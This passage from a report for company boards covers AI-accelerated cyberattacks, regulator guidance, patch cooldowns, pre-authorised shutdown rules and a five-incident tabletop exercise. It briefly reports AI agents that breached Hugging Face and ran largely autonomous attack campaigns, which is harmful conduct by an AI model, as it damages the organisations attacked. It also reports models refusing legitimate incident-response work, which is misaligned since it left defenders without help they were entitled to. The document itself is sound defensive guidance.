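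The timetable puts pre-authorised containment surprisingly late, listing it only under decoys and automated response, which take six to twelve months. Software that isolates a computer in seconds may well take that long to set up. But a board needs only one meeting to give a night analyst permission to act, and the retailer shouldn't wait a year for that permission.

Money will be harder to get than permission. *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a survey of 500 US security executives by the research firm IANS. Median budget growth was flat, and 55% of respondents had kept their budgets level or cut them. AI was the most popular use of new money, and software's share of spending had risen from 29% to 35%, almost equal to staff's share. A CISO's request for an AI tool therefore fits the spending trend better than a request for a fourth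 engineer.

Good relations with the board don't guarantee resources either. The security company Proofpoint surveyed 1,600 CISOs, and TechCentral.ie's *CISOs are feeling the security burden of accelerated AI use* reports that about 85% felt largely aligned with their boards. Yet 79% had to manage AI risks without a proportional rise in resources or expertise, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption brings new security headaches for already stretched CISOs* (2026). In the same survey, the share of CISOs who thought a serious attack likely within a year had fallen from 76% to 61%. Proofpoint published this in September, before most of the autumn's attacks, but a well-prepared director may bring it up if a CISO argues that the request is urgent.

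### What the advisers sell

A director may also ask who profits from the advice. Evron's company makes OpenAnt, one of the free tools the first action recommends, and Evron promotes *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* on the company's website. The SANS Institute, which sells security training, used its announcement to advertise its events. The first commercial product on the list of tools comes from Anthropic, whose model caused the alarm.

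There are fair replies to this. The briefing is free, and its licence forbids commercial use. It names competing products, including several open-source ones. Much of its advice concerns basics such as dividing networks, which companies can often do with equipment they already own. The 250 CISOs who reviewed it mostly buy security products rather than sell them, but they have their own interest because they run the departments that would receive the money.

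Security advisers often recommend things they also sell. The consultancy Protiviti (2026) sensibly argues for "controlled speed" in patching, with thorough tests and a way to reverse a bad patch. A few lines later, it offers to sell a "Mythos Response Capabilities Assessment". A board needn't reject such advice, but it can ask all advisers to mark which of their recommendations are for things they sell, and have someone independent check those before paying for them.

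### Patching fast and waiting on purpose

Faster patching raises the risk of installing malicious updates, which the briefing mentions only briefly. Most software includes packages that outsiders wrote, and many companies use tools that pick up new versions automatically. In September 2025 an attacker stole one maintainer's login and published malicious versions of packages that together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* reports that these versions were available for about two hours. Malicious versions of Axios, another common package, went unnoticed for roughly three hours after release, according to Datadog Security Labs. A company that patched on the day of release might have installed these versions, but waiting three days before every update would have prevented both attacks.

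However, waiting leaves known flaws open. The software developer Willison (2025) notes that when an update fixes a security flaw, every hour of delay gives attackers another hour to use it. The Cloud Security Alliance briefing acknowledges that a waiting period "directly competes with the need to patch faster" and says the conflict calls for nuance. That is true, but it doesn't tell an engineer whether to install a particular update now or wait.

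GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, has since adopted a usable rule. Its update tool now waits three days before proposing a routine new version but proposes security updates at once (*Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The rule works only if somebody has identified the update as a security fix. If a maintainer fixes a flaw in a routine release without saying so, customers wait three days for the fix while attackers can study the change.

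Nobody yet knows how well waiting periods work across many companies. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects and found that 135 had adopted a waiting period by April 2026, mostly for security reasons and usually for seven days. It left the effectiveness of waiting periods to future research. Until that research exists, the retailer could follow GitHub's rule and add its own rule to install security fixes for internet-facing systems on the same day, after an automatic test and with a way to undo them.

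### A promise to leave out

The briefing's talking points promise directors that its recommended changes will "return risk to pre-Mythos levels", but the document doesn't demonstrate this. It gives no figure for the earlier level of risk and no way to measure it, and elsewhere it tells CISOs that their existing risk measures may be wrong. The promise also contradicts the briefing's description of the acceleration as permanent and of Mythos as only the first of many waves. Since the briefing, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten a far harder test than any that Mythos Preview faced in the spring.

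The authors tell CISOs to adapt the talking points to their own situation, and they accept that damage has not grown as fast as the ability to attack. A CISO who repeats the promise anyway will have broken it by the first serious incident. It is safer to promise something the company can measure, such as a shutdown within 20 minutes at any hour.

### One page for the retailer's board

The retailer's request to its board could fit on one page. In this example, with invented figures throughout, online sales average £300,000 a day, or £12,500 an hour, and the finance team estimates that the theft of the customer database would cost £2 million.

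**The CISO asks the board to approve £300,000 for the next 90 days, about one day's online sales, and to grant the authority described below. The CISO will report progress on days 30, 60 and 90.**

| Request | Business loss it would limit | What the board can check on day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority for the night lead to take the sales system offline for an hour, or longer if neither the chief operating officer nor a named deputy answers | Theft of the customer database: £2 million | In two unannounced night drills on a copy of the system, the lead shuts it down within 20 minutes |
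| £80,000 for two contract engineers | Ten days offline after an attack through a known flaw: £3 million | No critical flaw on an internet-facing system has stayed open for more than three days, and no engineer is on call more than one week in four |
| £40,000 for AI review of the checkout code, including time to verify the results | Fraud and refunds after an attack on the checkout: £500,000 | The number of confirmed flaws that engineers have fixed, next to the number found |
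| £150,000 for phishing-resistant administrator logins and a separate network for customer data | One stolen account leading to a ten-day shutdown: £3 million | A hired tester with an ordinary employee's account fails to reach the data |
| A limit of five working days for finance and legal to decide on security purchases under £25,000 | A longer outage because a needed tool awaits a signature: £300,000 a day | The slowest decision of the quarter, in days |
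| £30,000 to rewrite the playbooks and rehearse them with executives | Slow recovery: £300,000 a day | The attendance sheet, and the share of agreed fixes that owners have completed |

Directors shouldn't add up the middle column, because one attack could cause several of these losses at once. The CISO should tell them that granting the request would make these losses less likely or smaller but wouldn't rule them out.

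The night lead's authority to order a shutdown is the item most likely to worry the board. A needless one-hour shutdown costs £12,500 and a stolen database costs £2 million, so the company could afford 160 needless shutdowns for every theft that a timely one prevented. On the busiest night of the year, when an hour might bring in ten times as much, it could afford 16. Both figures assume that the shutdown comes early enough to save the data, so the drill measures how many minutes it takes. If the budget is frozen, the board can still grant this authority and impose the five-day limit on purchasing decisions, since neither requires new money.

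## What governments and regulators ask of boards

The retailer's directors could have heard much of their CISO's case from the government first. In 2026, several governments and regulators wrote to company leaders about frontier AI, and more than one warned them not to leave the matter to the IT department. Five documents, published between April and September, cover most of what officials now ask of boards. None created a legal duty, though some recipient companies already had strict duties under existing law.

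### Five documents and their legal force

Britain was the first to act. Its technology secretary and security minister sent an open letter to business leaders on 15 April, the week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), asked any board that hadn't recently discussed cyber risk to do so at its next meeting, and told companies to plan and rehearse their response to a serious incident. It also recommended the NCSC's free warning service and Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for basic protections such as up-to-date software. It acknowledged that these are the same measures that protect against ordinary attacks.

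On 5 May, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA) wrote to a narrower audience, the boards and senior leaders of all owners of critical information infrastructure (the computer systems that essential services depend on). Singapore's digital ministry said the letter set out "clear expectations", including a review of each owner's cyber risk in light of AI-enabled threats (MDDI, 2026). CSA has since called the contents recommendations, and has begun technical training for security staff in essential-service sectors.

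In June the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, signed a statement addressed to leaders in every industry. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for Australia's cyber defence, published guidance for directors that it wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors. In September the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published a review of what firms had told it about frontier AI.

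| Document | Audience | Legal force | What leaders should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall and Jarvis, April | All British businesses | None | Discuss cyber risk regularly, rehearse a serious incident, get basic protections certified, sign up for warnings |
| CSA, May | Boards and senior leaders of critical infrastructure owners in Singapore | Expectations from an agency that can also issue orders | Review cyber risk in light of AI-enabled attacks |
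| Five Eyes cyber security agencies, June | Leaders in all industries, including software vendors | None | Give security leaders authority and resources, expose fewer systems, patch faster, replace or isolate old systems, limit access, test response plans |
| Australian Signals Directorate, August | Directors and senior leaders | None | Put a list of questions to management and oversee repairs in order of urgency |
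| FCA, September | British financial firms, especially small and medium-sized ones | None | Consider who acts on AI findings, where repairs will get stuck and whether suppliers are ready |

The Singapore letter has the most authority behind it because the agency can direct infrastructure owners to act under the country's Cybersecurity Act. In May, the agency was already reviewing those owners' obligations to account for faster attacks.

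Voluntary advice can also matter after a breach. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026) says that a related document the agency published in April is non-binding, but suggests that organisations compare their defences with it and record the steps they take. This is sensible in other countries too, because directors who have to explain a breach will want to show what they did after the warnings.

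British financial firms have less freedom to ignore such documents than the table implies. In May the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury told them to plan for frontier AI risks in line with the existing rules on operational resilience, which concern a firm's ability to keep its services running through a disruption. The three bodies said they didn't intend to introduce new expectations, so a bank that ignores the statement can be in breach only of the existing rules.

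The advice on patching, access and old systems is much the same everywhere, but officials differ more on when companies should start using AI for defence. The Five Eyes agencies said that attackers already use it and defenders must do the same. Two months later the Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber chief had signed that statement, listed AI for defence as a medium-term priority, after patching, access controls and incident plans. The Cloud Security Alliance briefing calls for security staff to use AI agents this week. The Australian sequence probably suits the retailer better, since a team short of engineers would have trouble checking what an AI tool finds.

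### A continuum or a step change

Officials also disagree about how new the danger is. Tan Kiat How, a Singaporean minister, told parliament on 5 May that the abilities of Mythos Preview were "part of a continuum rather than a step change". He noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had comparable skills and was easier to obtain, and he expected open models to catch up within months. He also saw AI-enabled attacks as amplifying a risk the financial system already faced. The same month, the FCA, Bank of England and Treasury called frontier models "a step-change in capability".

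British officials also disagreed about how much more capable Mythos Preview was. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI had found it "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any earlier model. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services about the same evaluation. It called the model "incrementally more capable", though it too saw a clear escalation.

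Tan and the British financial authorities disagree partly because they made different comparisons, so their statements can both be true. Tan compared one model with its rivals and said it was slightly ahead of a fast-moving group. The authorities compared frontier models with skilled people and said that the models already achieved more, faster and at lower cost.

The choice still affects what a board does. Directors who believe in a single jump may approve an emergency programme and consider the matter closed when it ends. If directors accept Tan's view, they have to expect further models and keep revising their plans. The Astra models' results since then support him on this point.

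Another part of his answer now looks dated. Tan said that nobody had yet seen AI agents run a whole campaign by themselves, but that it was a matter of time. By December the FBI described campaigns with limited human involvement, close to what he expected. In August, when a member of parliament asked about reports that OpenAI models had carried out attacks autonomously, MDDI referred her to the May reply. Three months is a long time to rely on one assessment when the Five Eyes agencies warn that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months.

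### Confidence that controls will work

A control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits an attack, such as a second login step, a backup or a rule about who may shut down a system. The Five Eyes agencies say that having controls isn't enough, and that leaders "must be confident those controls will perform during a real incident".

This demand is harder to meet than it looks, because most of what a board normally sees concerns whether controls exist. An auditor typically checks a control during working hours, with the person who runs it present and every other system working. An intruder may arrive at night, when that person is asleep, and may already have disabled the messaging system staff use to reach each other. The retailer's written rule on shutdowns named a responsible executive and had a good reason behind it. It could have passed an audit, but it failed because nobody had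 tried it at 2 a.m.

Directors can therefore reasonably be confident in a control only if somebody has tested it under conditions like those of an attack. Testing a backup might mean restoring the data while the usual administrator's account is locked. Testing a shutdown might mean running a night drill like the one the retailer's CISO proposed. The results are less reliable if the staff knew the date or if the team being tested wrote the report on its own performance.

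The agencies don't define how much confidence is enough, and no test can prove that a control will withstand every attack. A board could set its own standard by asking for a one-page list of the controls that protect the organization's most valuable data, with the date, conditions and result of each control's last test. Controls with no recorded test should be first in the next round.

The agencies also ask leaders to reassess long-standing trade-offs. The retailer made one when it reserved shutdown decisions for the chief operating officer, accepting a slower response in return for fewer needless interruptions. That may have been reasonable when intruders took a week to find the customer database. Many companies delay patches for a similar reason, because an update that breaks the checkout loses money immediately, while an unpatched flaw may never cost anything. Directors approved these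 trade-offs based on assumptions about attackers, and they can now ask someone to check those assumptions.

### When an attack takes hours

The Australian Signals Directorate wants boards to ask management, among other questions, whether the company could still detect and respond to attacks that took hours instead of days.

The change matters because a company's own delays don't get shorter when attacks do. The retailer waited three hours and 25 minutes for approval. In an attack lasting three days, that wait would use up about a twentieth of the time available, and the company could probably recover from it. In an attack lasting three hours, the intruder would finish before approval came. A weekly security meeting, or a contract that gives the night-time monitoring company four hours to answer a call, can cause the same problem. Staff have often forgotten why these intervals exist, and a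 board that asks only about new security tools won't hear about them.

A manager can in good faith answer "yes" to most of the Australian questions without knowing whether the answer is true. A director learns more by asking for a record, and three of the questions are easy to rephrase as requests for one.

The record for the question about days and hours is the log of an unannounced drill. It should show when the monitoring system raised the alert, when a person read it, when someone ordered the shutdown and when the system went offline, not just the total time. At the retailer, the log would have shown 15 minutes of investigation followed by 205 minutes of waiting for permission. Many companies would buy faster detection software after such an incident, but it could only have shortened the 15 minutes of investigation.

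Another question in the guidance is whether the company is putting off repairs because a weakness seems minor. A director can request a list of the flaws the company has decided not to fix for now, with the age of each one and the name of whoever accepted the risk. A tester should then try to combine them, because frontier models can link several minor flaws into a serious attack. Suppose the retailer has a staff page that reveals usernames, a test server that allows unlimited password guesses, and a forgotten connection from that server to the customer database. Each flaw might be rated low in severity, but an outsider could combine them to reach the data. A useful report would describe the routes the tester found and the cheapest place to block each one.

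Another question is whether the most important services could continue if an attacker compromised a critical system. The evidence is a live test in which staff rebuild the sales system from backup on clean equipment. The test report should state how long the rebuild took and how many hours of orders were missing from the restored copy. A nightly message that the backup "completed successfully" shows only that the copying finished. If the rebuild took 30 hours and the directors had assumed four, they would learn that an attack could cost about £375,000 in online sales, at the retailer's average of £12,500 an hour. They could then decide whether to pay for a faster rebuild or for a way to take orders without the system.

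Directors who want an easier start can ask about the results of the last tabletop exercise, as New Zealand's NCSC suggests leaders do. If no results can be found, directors can leave the more detailed requests until the organisation has run an exercise.

### More findings than repairs

The same agency suggests asking how the company's system for managing flaws would cope with more frequent patching. When the FCA asked firms how they were using, testing and preparing for frontier models, they said AI was helping them find, confirm and rank flaws faster than they could respond to them. Firms discarded many of the findings after expert review, but the genuine flaws that remained still put considerable pressure on the people who make and test repairs.

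The FCA concluded that organisational readiness is the main challenge. Firms told it that the value they got from AI depended less on their choice of model than on what surrounded it, including specialist tools, limits on what the model could do, and people able to judge its output. Some firms had started with a small, targeted use of AI to find out where their procedures would stall. They learned who was actually responsible for a repair and whether the teams that approve changes could handle more of them.

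This makes remediation capacity a proper concern for directors. The slowest step limits how quickly flaws are fixed, and that step is often outside the security team. Suppose 40 confirmed flaws reach the retailer each week. Its three engineers can write 45 fixes a week, but the company can test only 25 because it has just one copy of the sales system to test them on. The queue grows by 15 a week and reaches 195 after a quarter, even though the engineers can truthfully report that they are keeping up. Hiring a fourth engineer wouldn't shorten the queue, but a second test system or more automated testing would, and removing some old software might.

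Directors can check whether repairs are keeping pace with new flaws without reviewing every flaw. Each month they could ask how many confirmed flaws arrived, how many repairs somebody has verified, and how long the oldest flaw on an internet-facing system has been waiting. If new flaws outnumber verified repairs for two months running, they could ask which step has the longest queue. They should also ask how many repairs caused an outage, because a team under pressure to close flaws may be tempted to test less. The FCA warns firms to consider whether they can speed up without making their systems unstable.

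The review is limited to what firms told the FCA, which didn't publish the number of firms or measure their backlogs. Firms that already test frontier models may also be better equipped than the small and medium-sized ones that the FCA particularly wants to help. Still, a firm has little to gain from telling its regulator that it can't keep up, which makes the claim easier to believe. The claim is also consistent with VulnCheck's count of Glasswing's results in open-source software, where findings far outnumbered fixes. The FCA states that the review introduces no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations.

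### What the law already requires

Binding duties come from older laws, written without frontier AI in mind. The broadest of the main examples is NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity law for what it calls "essential and important entities" in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 of *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text* requires the governing body of such an organisation to approve its cybersecurity measures and oversee their implementation. Its members must also take training. National law must allow the governing body to be held liable if the organisation breaks the rules on those measures.

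The law firm DLA Piper (2025) says the training should enable directors to identify and assess cyber risks. A board can't meet these duties just by appointing a good CISO. Each member state writes the NIS2 directive into its own law, so how much a director personally stands to lose varies by country. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, notes that the precise form of liability also depends on those national laws, and thinks that losing contracts may be a greater risk than an investigation for some organisations.

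NIS2 is vaguer about testing. It requires organisations to have procedures for assessing whether their measures work, but not to hold an exercise every year. The European Commission proposed changes to the directive in January 2026. According to the European Parliament's *Amending the NIS 2 Directive as regards simplification measures*, one aim is to let organisations use European security certificates to make compliance easier. Covington's *European Commission proposes targeted amendments to NIS2 to simplify compliance* predicted negotiations later in 2026, and the draft gives member states 12 months to apply the changes once they take effect. Boards should work from the current text for now.

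Financial companies in the EU face more specific demands under DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). According to EUR-Lex's summary, *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector*, banks, insurers, investment firms and others must be able to withstand, respond to and recover from disruption to their technology. Article 5 makes the governing body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk and requires it to approve and periodically review the resilience budget. All but the smallest firms must test the systems behind their critical functions, and their response and recovery plans, at least once a year. Firms selected by authorities must also undergo a more demanding test at least every three years, in which testers imitate real attackers against live systems.

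New York's financial cybersecurity regulation (23 NYCRR Part 500) comes closest to requiring the kind of exercise the retailer needed. As amended in 2023, it requires the board or an equivalent body to oversee cyber risk, understand it well enough to do so, review management's reports regularly and confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources. Companies must test their incident response plans at least once a year with all staff and managers critical to the response, and also test whether they can restore important data from backups. The state exempts very small companies from several of these duties.

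These laws set only a minimum. A bank could meet its legal duty every January with a scenario in which the intruder takes a week. Its directors would have considered the subject, as the law requires, but they would still need to ask whether the scenario's assumptions are out of date.

The retailer probably falls outside all three laws because it is British and isn't a financial company, though data protection law still governs how it secures customer records. The advice from Kendall and Jarvis and the Five Eyes statement isn't binding on its board. The board could still adopt the New York rule voluntarily. That rule requires an annual exercise with every manager who is critical to the response, so the retailer would have had to include its chief operating officer.

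### How confident directors are

Most directors think their boards are handling AI and cyber risk well. The advisory firm BDO surveyed more than 200 directors of US companies in June 2026 and published the results in October. According to Geller (2026), in *Boards confident on cybersecurity, AI oversight, but tech changes outpace readiness*, 80% said their board had a clear governance framework for overseeing AI adoption and cybersecurity risk. Nearly half thought board members need cybersecurity expertise. Jaeger (2026), in *BDO 2026 Board Survey*, reports that the directors expected keeping pace with AI and other new technology to be their most significant challenge.

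The 80% measures how directors rate their own arrangements. A company can have a framework that clearly states which committee receives the security report and still have nobody able to shut down a system on a Sunday night. The question also combined AI adoption with cybersecurity, so a director thinking mainly of the company's chatbot policy could have agreed. With about 200 respondents, the figure could be off by five or six percentage points in either direction even if BDO had picked them at random. The directors also answered before the autumn's attacks.

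PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), a larger survey of about 600 directors of US public companies, found more concern. OKDIARIO's *El 71% de los consejeros cree que necesita más formación en IA* reports that 93% were concerned about the effect of a cyber incident on their company in the next three years, and 40% were very concerned. Over the previous 12 months, 58% of boards had increased their contact with the CISO, while 44% had clarified how staff should escalate a serious incident. A clear escalation procedure would have helped the retailer's analyst more than extra meetings between the board and the CISO.

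Security staff are less positive about their boards. ITPro's *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack* reports that almost half of the European professionals in ISACA's 2026 survey weren't confident that their board had given security enough priority. More than half expected no increase in their budget over the next year. The comparison with BDO's figure is loose because the surveys covered different continents and asked different questions.

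KPMG Japan surveyed security managers and staff at 420 listed or large unlisted companies between June and August. Mynavi News' *サイバー被害企業の41.4％で経済的損失、KPMGが420社のセキュリティ実態を調査* (2026) reports that 56.9% of the companies had raised their security spending from the year before. But only 52.1% said they patched urgent flaws within a month of disclosure, and 46.9% had nobody working on security full-time. Only 21.8% ran exercises that included executives, so at most of these companies the people who would have to approve a shutdown don't practise doing it.

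## Rehearsing five serious incidents in one week

Companies that rehearse every year, as New York's rule requires, usually rehearse one attack at a time. Three days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic advised security teams to run a harder tabletop exercise, in which five incidents happen in the same week. The advice is a short item in *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), a list of recommendations by members of Anthropic's security and research teams.

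Anthropic published the list on its product blog under the label Claude Enterprise, the service it sells to businesses, and the page links to prices and sales staff. Many of the items recommend using AI models, which Anthropic has a commercial interest in promoting. That interest is less of a concern for the five-incident exercise, since anyone can run it with paper and a clock.

### Why five

According to Anthropic, the standard tabletop exercise assumes that one critical flaw with a working exploit arrives on a Monday. Anthropic expects AI models to find vast numbers of old bugs within two years and combine them into working attacks. It tells companies to plan for about ten times as many reported flaws. *When AI becomes the cyber attacker* (2026), a law-firm analysis from Data Protection Report, predicts that attackers will run several AI-enabled attacks at once without more people.

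Anthropic doesn't explain why it chose five, but a rough calculation gives a sense of how extreme that is. Suppose a company averages six serious incidents a year, occurring at random and independently of each other. The chance of having at least one week in the year with two or more incidents is just over a quarter. For five or more, it is about one in 120,000. If incidents became ten times as common, the chance of a week with five or more would rise to nearly 30%.

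A tenfold rise in known flaws won't necessarily cause a tenfold rise in incidents, because attackers never use most flaws. For most companies, rehearsing five incidents in a week is therefore a stress test, deliberately harsher than what they expect. Two in a week is a realistic forecast even at the old rate. Real incidents also cluster more than the calculation assumes. For example, several attackers may try a newly disclosed flaw in the same few days, and a company may run the affected software on 40 machines.

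### Notes for AI, decisions for people

Anthropic also divides the work of an incident between AI and people. AI models take notes, collect evidence, follow leads that staff haven't reached yet and draft the report afterwards. They also do the first check of every alert, with read-only access to data. People decide on containment, disclosure and what to tell customers. This division is meant to let them make decisions without waiting for colleagues to collect evidence or write it up.

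There is some evidence that AI can do part of the work of responding to an incident. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. This is one company's estimate of its own work. The first models staff tried refused to help because their safeguards didn't distinguish a responder examining attack code from an attacker, so staff switched to an open model running on their own computers.

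Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, concludes in a post for SANS that companies should test such a model before they need it. He doesn't think a procedure for requesting an exception from the provider is an adequate fallback.

For first checks of alerts, Anthropic suggests starting with one rule that produces many false alarms and comparing the model's verdicts with a human reviewer's for two weeks. The trial is easy to run, but two weeks may not include a real attack. High agreement might then mean only that both dismissed the same false alarms. The reviewer could add a few simulated attacks to test whether the model flags them.

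### Enough people for the week, too few on Wednesday

Suppose the retailer can call on its three security engineers and nine other people from IT, software development and an outside contractor. Over five days, these 12 responders can supply 60 person-days of work. Five incidents occur, and each needs four people for three days, so together they also require 60 person-days. Two start on Monday, two on Tuesday and one on Wednesday.

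| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two incidents from Monday | 8 | 8 | 8 | | | 24 |
| Two incidents from Tuesday | | 8 | 8 | 8 | | 24 |
| One incident from Wednesday | | | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| **People needed** | **8** | **16** | **20** | **12** | **4** | **60** |
| **People available** | **12** | **12** | **12** | **12** | **12** | **60** |
| **Spare or short** | **+4** | **−4** | **−8** | **0** | **+8** | **0** |

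On Wednesday the company needs 20 people and has 12, even though the two weekly totals match. A manager who compares only the totals will miss this shortage, because that comparison treats spare people on Monday and Friday as if they could work on Tuesday and Wednesday. Monday's four spare people can't work on incidents that haven't started, so even with a perfect schedule, four person-days of work would be left over on Friday evening.

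AI would narrow the gap but might not close it. If it let three people do the work of four, the company would still need 15 people on Wednesday. If it shortened each incident from three days to two, the weekly total would fall to 40 person-days, well within the company's capacity, but the company would still need 16 people on Tuesday.

The example also overstates the company's capacity by treating its people as interchangeable. Perhaps only two of the 12 know the customer database, and the nine from outside the security team have other jobs. Even a single attack can exhaust a team. After the April 2025 attack on Marks & Spencer, the retailer's chairman, Archie Norman, told MPs that its cyber team had slept three hours a night for a week, according to The Grocer.

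### Choosing what waits

The retailer can staff three incidents at once with four people on each. If each team finishes its incident before starting another, Tuesday's second incident and Wednesday's incident both wait until Thursday and continue into the weekend or the following week. Splitting everyone evenly would avoid choosing which incidents wait, but each would have fewer than three people on Wednesday. Work on all five would be slow, including any in which an intruder was still copying data.

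Handling incidents in order of arrival isn't much better. Suppose that on Monday someone using a stolen administrator account starts copying customer records, and attackers exploit a flaw in the online checkout. On Tuesday ransomware hits the delivery company, whose systems connect to the retailer's, and an intruder gets into staff email. On Wednesday an engineer finds that a test server has installed a malicious software update. The test server would be handled last, although it may hold a password for the live checkout.

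A better way to decide which incidents can wait is to ask how much worse each one gets every hour, and whether a quick containment step would stop that. One engineer could cut the connection to the delivery company in 15 minutes. Parcels would go out late, but the ransomware couldn't spread through that connection, and four people could work on something else for two days. The security team can advise which incidents are safe to leave contained but unresolved. Whether late parcels are acceptable is a business decision, so it belongs to the chief operating officer. Each incident left waiting also needs someone to watch it and a set time for the group to reconsider it.

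Incidents can interfere with one another too. Data Protection Report warns that containing one attack can speed up the damage from another, and that several reporting deadlines can run at once. If the retailer shuts down staff email to remove the intruder, the engineers repairing the checkout may lose the messages they depend on. The company's only lawyer, who isn't included in the staffing table, may run out of time before anyone else does.

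### From 195 minutes to 35

A team can put an incident on hold only if somebody can order containment quickly. On an ordinary weekday when everyone answers the phone, detection might take 20 minutes, escalation to the right executive 40, the executive's decision 120 and the shutdown itself 15. That is 195 minutes in total, 160 of them spent getting permission. If the duty lead is pre-authorised to order the shutdown, only detection and the shutdown remain, which take 35 minutes. Because the shutdown takes 15 minutes, this would also meet the CISO's target of a shutdown within 20 minutes of a confirmed intrusion.

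Simultaneous incidents widen the difference, because an executive can properly consider only one at a time. If both of Monday's attacks began together and the same executive handled them one after the other, the second shutdown would happen after 315 minutes. Two duty staff with pre-authorised actions could still complete both shutdowns in 35 minutes.

Under this arrangement, executives still decide how to weigh lost sales against stolen data, but they do it before an attack, when they have time to think and the finance director is in the room. During the attack, the duty lead only has to check whether the agreed conditions apply.

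The 35 minutes also depend on an alert reaching a person. The SANS Institute reports that alerts at Hugging Face fired over a weekend at the wrong severity, and nobody on call received a page. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Slow approval delays repairs as well as shutdowns. Anthropic recommends patching internet-facing applications within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available, and describes a two-week approval cycle for patches as a security risk in itself. Companies can avoid the wait with an emergency change procedure that sets in advance who may approve an urgent fix and how fast. The procedure should also state the shortest acceptable test and how to undo the fix if it fails.

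The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, guidance for large organisations, asks boards to accept at a formal meeting that fast or faulty fixes will sometimes briefly take internet-facing services offline. Recording this decision in the minutes protects an engineer who installs a bad patch while working at the speed the board wanted.

### When the shutdown was a mistake

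The CISO's estimate that the retailer could afford 160 needless shutdowns for every theft prevented counts only lost sales. Some customers who can't order a present on 20 December won't come back. In a hospital, a needless shutdown could delay treatment. An attacker who learns the rule could also set off the alarm deliberately and close the shop without breaking in any further.

Even after a real attack, it's hard to judge whether a shutdown was worth its cost. According to Beyond the Vote, which summarises parliamentary hearings, Marks & Spencer told MPs that it had shut down systems itself and that more than half of its systems were unaffected. The company expected the attack to reduce that year's profits by £300 million. Outsiders can't tell how much of this the shutdown caused or how much further loss it prevented.

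The Australian guidance says automated responses should be "pre-approved, narrowly-scoped, and reversible", which is also a good standard for what a person may do alone at night. The retailer's written rule might read:

> The night lead may take the sales system offline for one hour if an administrator's account is copying customer records and the account's owner has not confirmed the activity within five minutes. The night lead then calls the chief operating officer, the first deputy and the second deputy, in that order. The first to answer decides whether to extend the shutdown. If nobody has answered after 30 minutes, the night lead may extend it.

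The rule needs two deputies because one will sometimes be on holiday. Neither should be someone other plans also rely on. In a week with five incidents, the CISO, whom many companies would choose, will probably be dealing with another one when called.

A limit on repeated shutdowns would make false alarms less useful to an attacker. But if the night lead could act only once a day, an intruder could set off a false alarm at midnight and steal the data an hour later. It would be safer to let the second shutdown go ahead and require a deputy to join the call while the system is off.

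Somebody should review every shutdown within a few days and judge it by what the night lead knew at the time. If the conditions for a shutdown were met, the decision was correct even if the alarm was false, and the board should consider changing the conditions. If the company punishes one reasonable mistake, the next night lead will hesitate. Reviewers should also look at alarms that nobody acted on, because a year without a needless shutdown may mean staff are afraid to use their authority.

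Companies also have to decide how much authority to give software. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* distinguishes automation that carries out approved actions from AI that evaluates the situation itself, and argues that the important difference is who holds the authority to decide. The retailer could let software disable a single account under a fixed rule, but leave the decision to shut down the sales system to a person. The Hugging Face post-mortem that Lee co-wrote recommends that companies give each of their own AI agents a named owner with authority to shut it down.

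### A half-day exercise

The exercise planned below lasts four hours. The participants are the night lead, the CISO, the chief operating officer and first deputy, the head of engineering, the lawyer and the head of communications. The data collector also times each decision. The group should agree on the pass criteria beforehand. Hurley reports in *How to get your tabletop exercise started* that the incident-response company CYGNVS gives the same advice and suggests measuring response time and whether people escalated correctly.

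The facilitator also needs 12 cards, each with a real responder's name and skills, and a chart of the week. Whenever an incident opens, the group assigns four cards to it for each of the next three days. The cards run out on Tuesday. The facilitator can let the group improvise, then insist on a clear decision on Wednesday.

| Time | Inject | Decision | Owner | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
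| 9.00 | None: the facilitator explains the aim, the cards and the no-fault rule | None | Facilitator | Everyone can state their own role |
| 9.15 | Monday, 2 a.m.: an administrator's account is copying customer records, and the chief operating officer's phone goes to voicemail | Take the sales system offline? | Night lead | Orders the shutdown within 5 minutes and can show the written authority |
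| 9.35 | Monday, 10 a.m.: attackers are exploiting a flaw in the checkout, and the supplier's fix is an hour old | Install the fix now, or close the checkout during tests? | Head of engineering | Within 10 minutes, names the shortest acceptable test and the person who can undo the fix |
| 9.55 | Tuesday, 8 a.m.: ransomware hits the delivery company | Disconnect its systems? | First deputy | Decides within 10 minutes and says what evidence would justify reconnecting |
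| 10.15 | Tuesday, 11 a.m.: an intruder is reading staff email | Where will responders talk, and should everyone's password change? | CISO | All participants have the backup contact details on paper |
| 10.35 | Break | | | |
| 10.50 | Wednesday, 9 a.m.: a test server has installed a malicious update, and five incidents need 20 people | Which incidents wait? | Chief operating officer, with advice from the CISO | Within 15 minutes, every waiting incident has a containment step, a person watching it and a review time |
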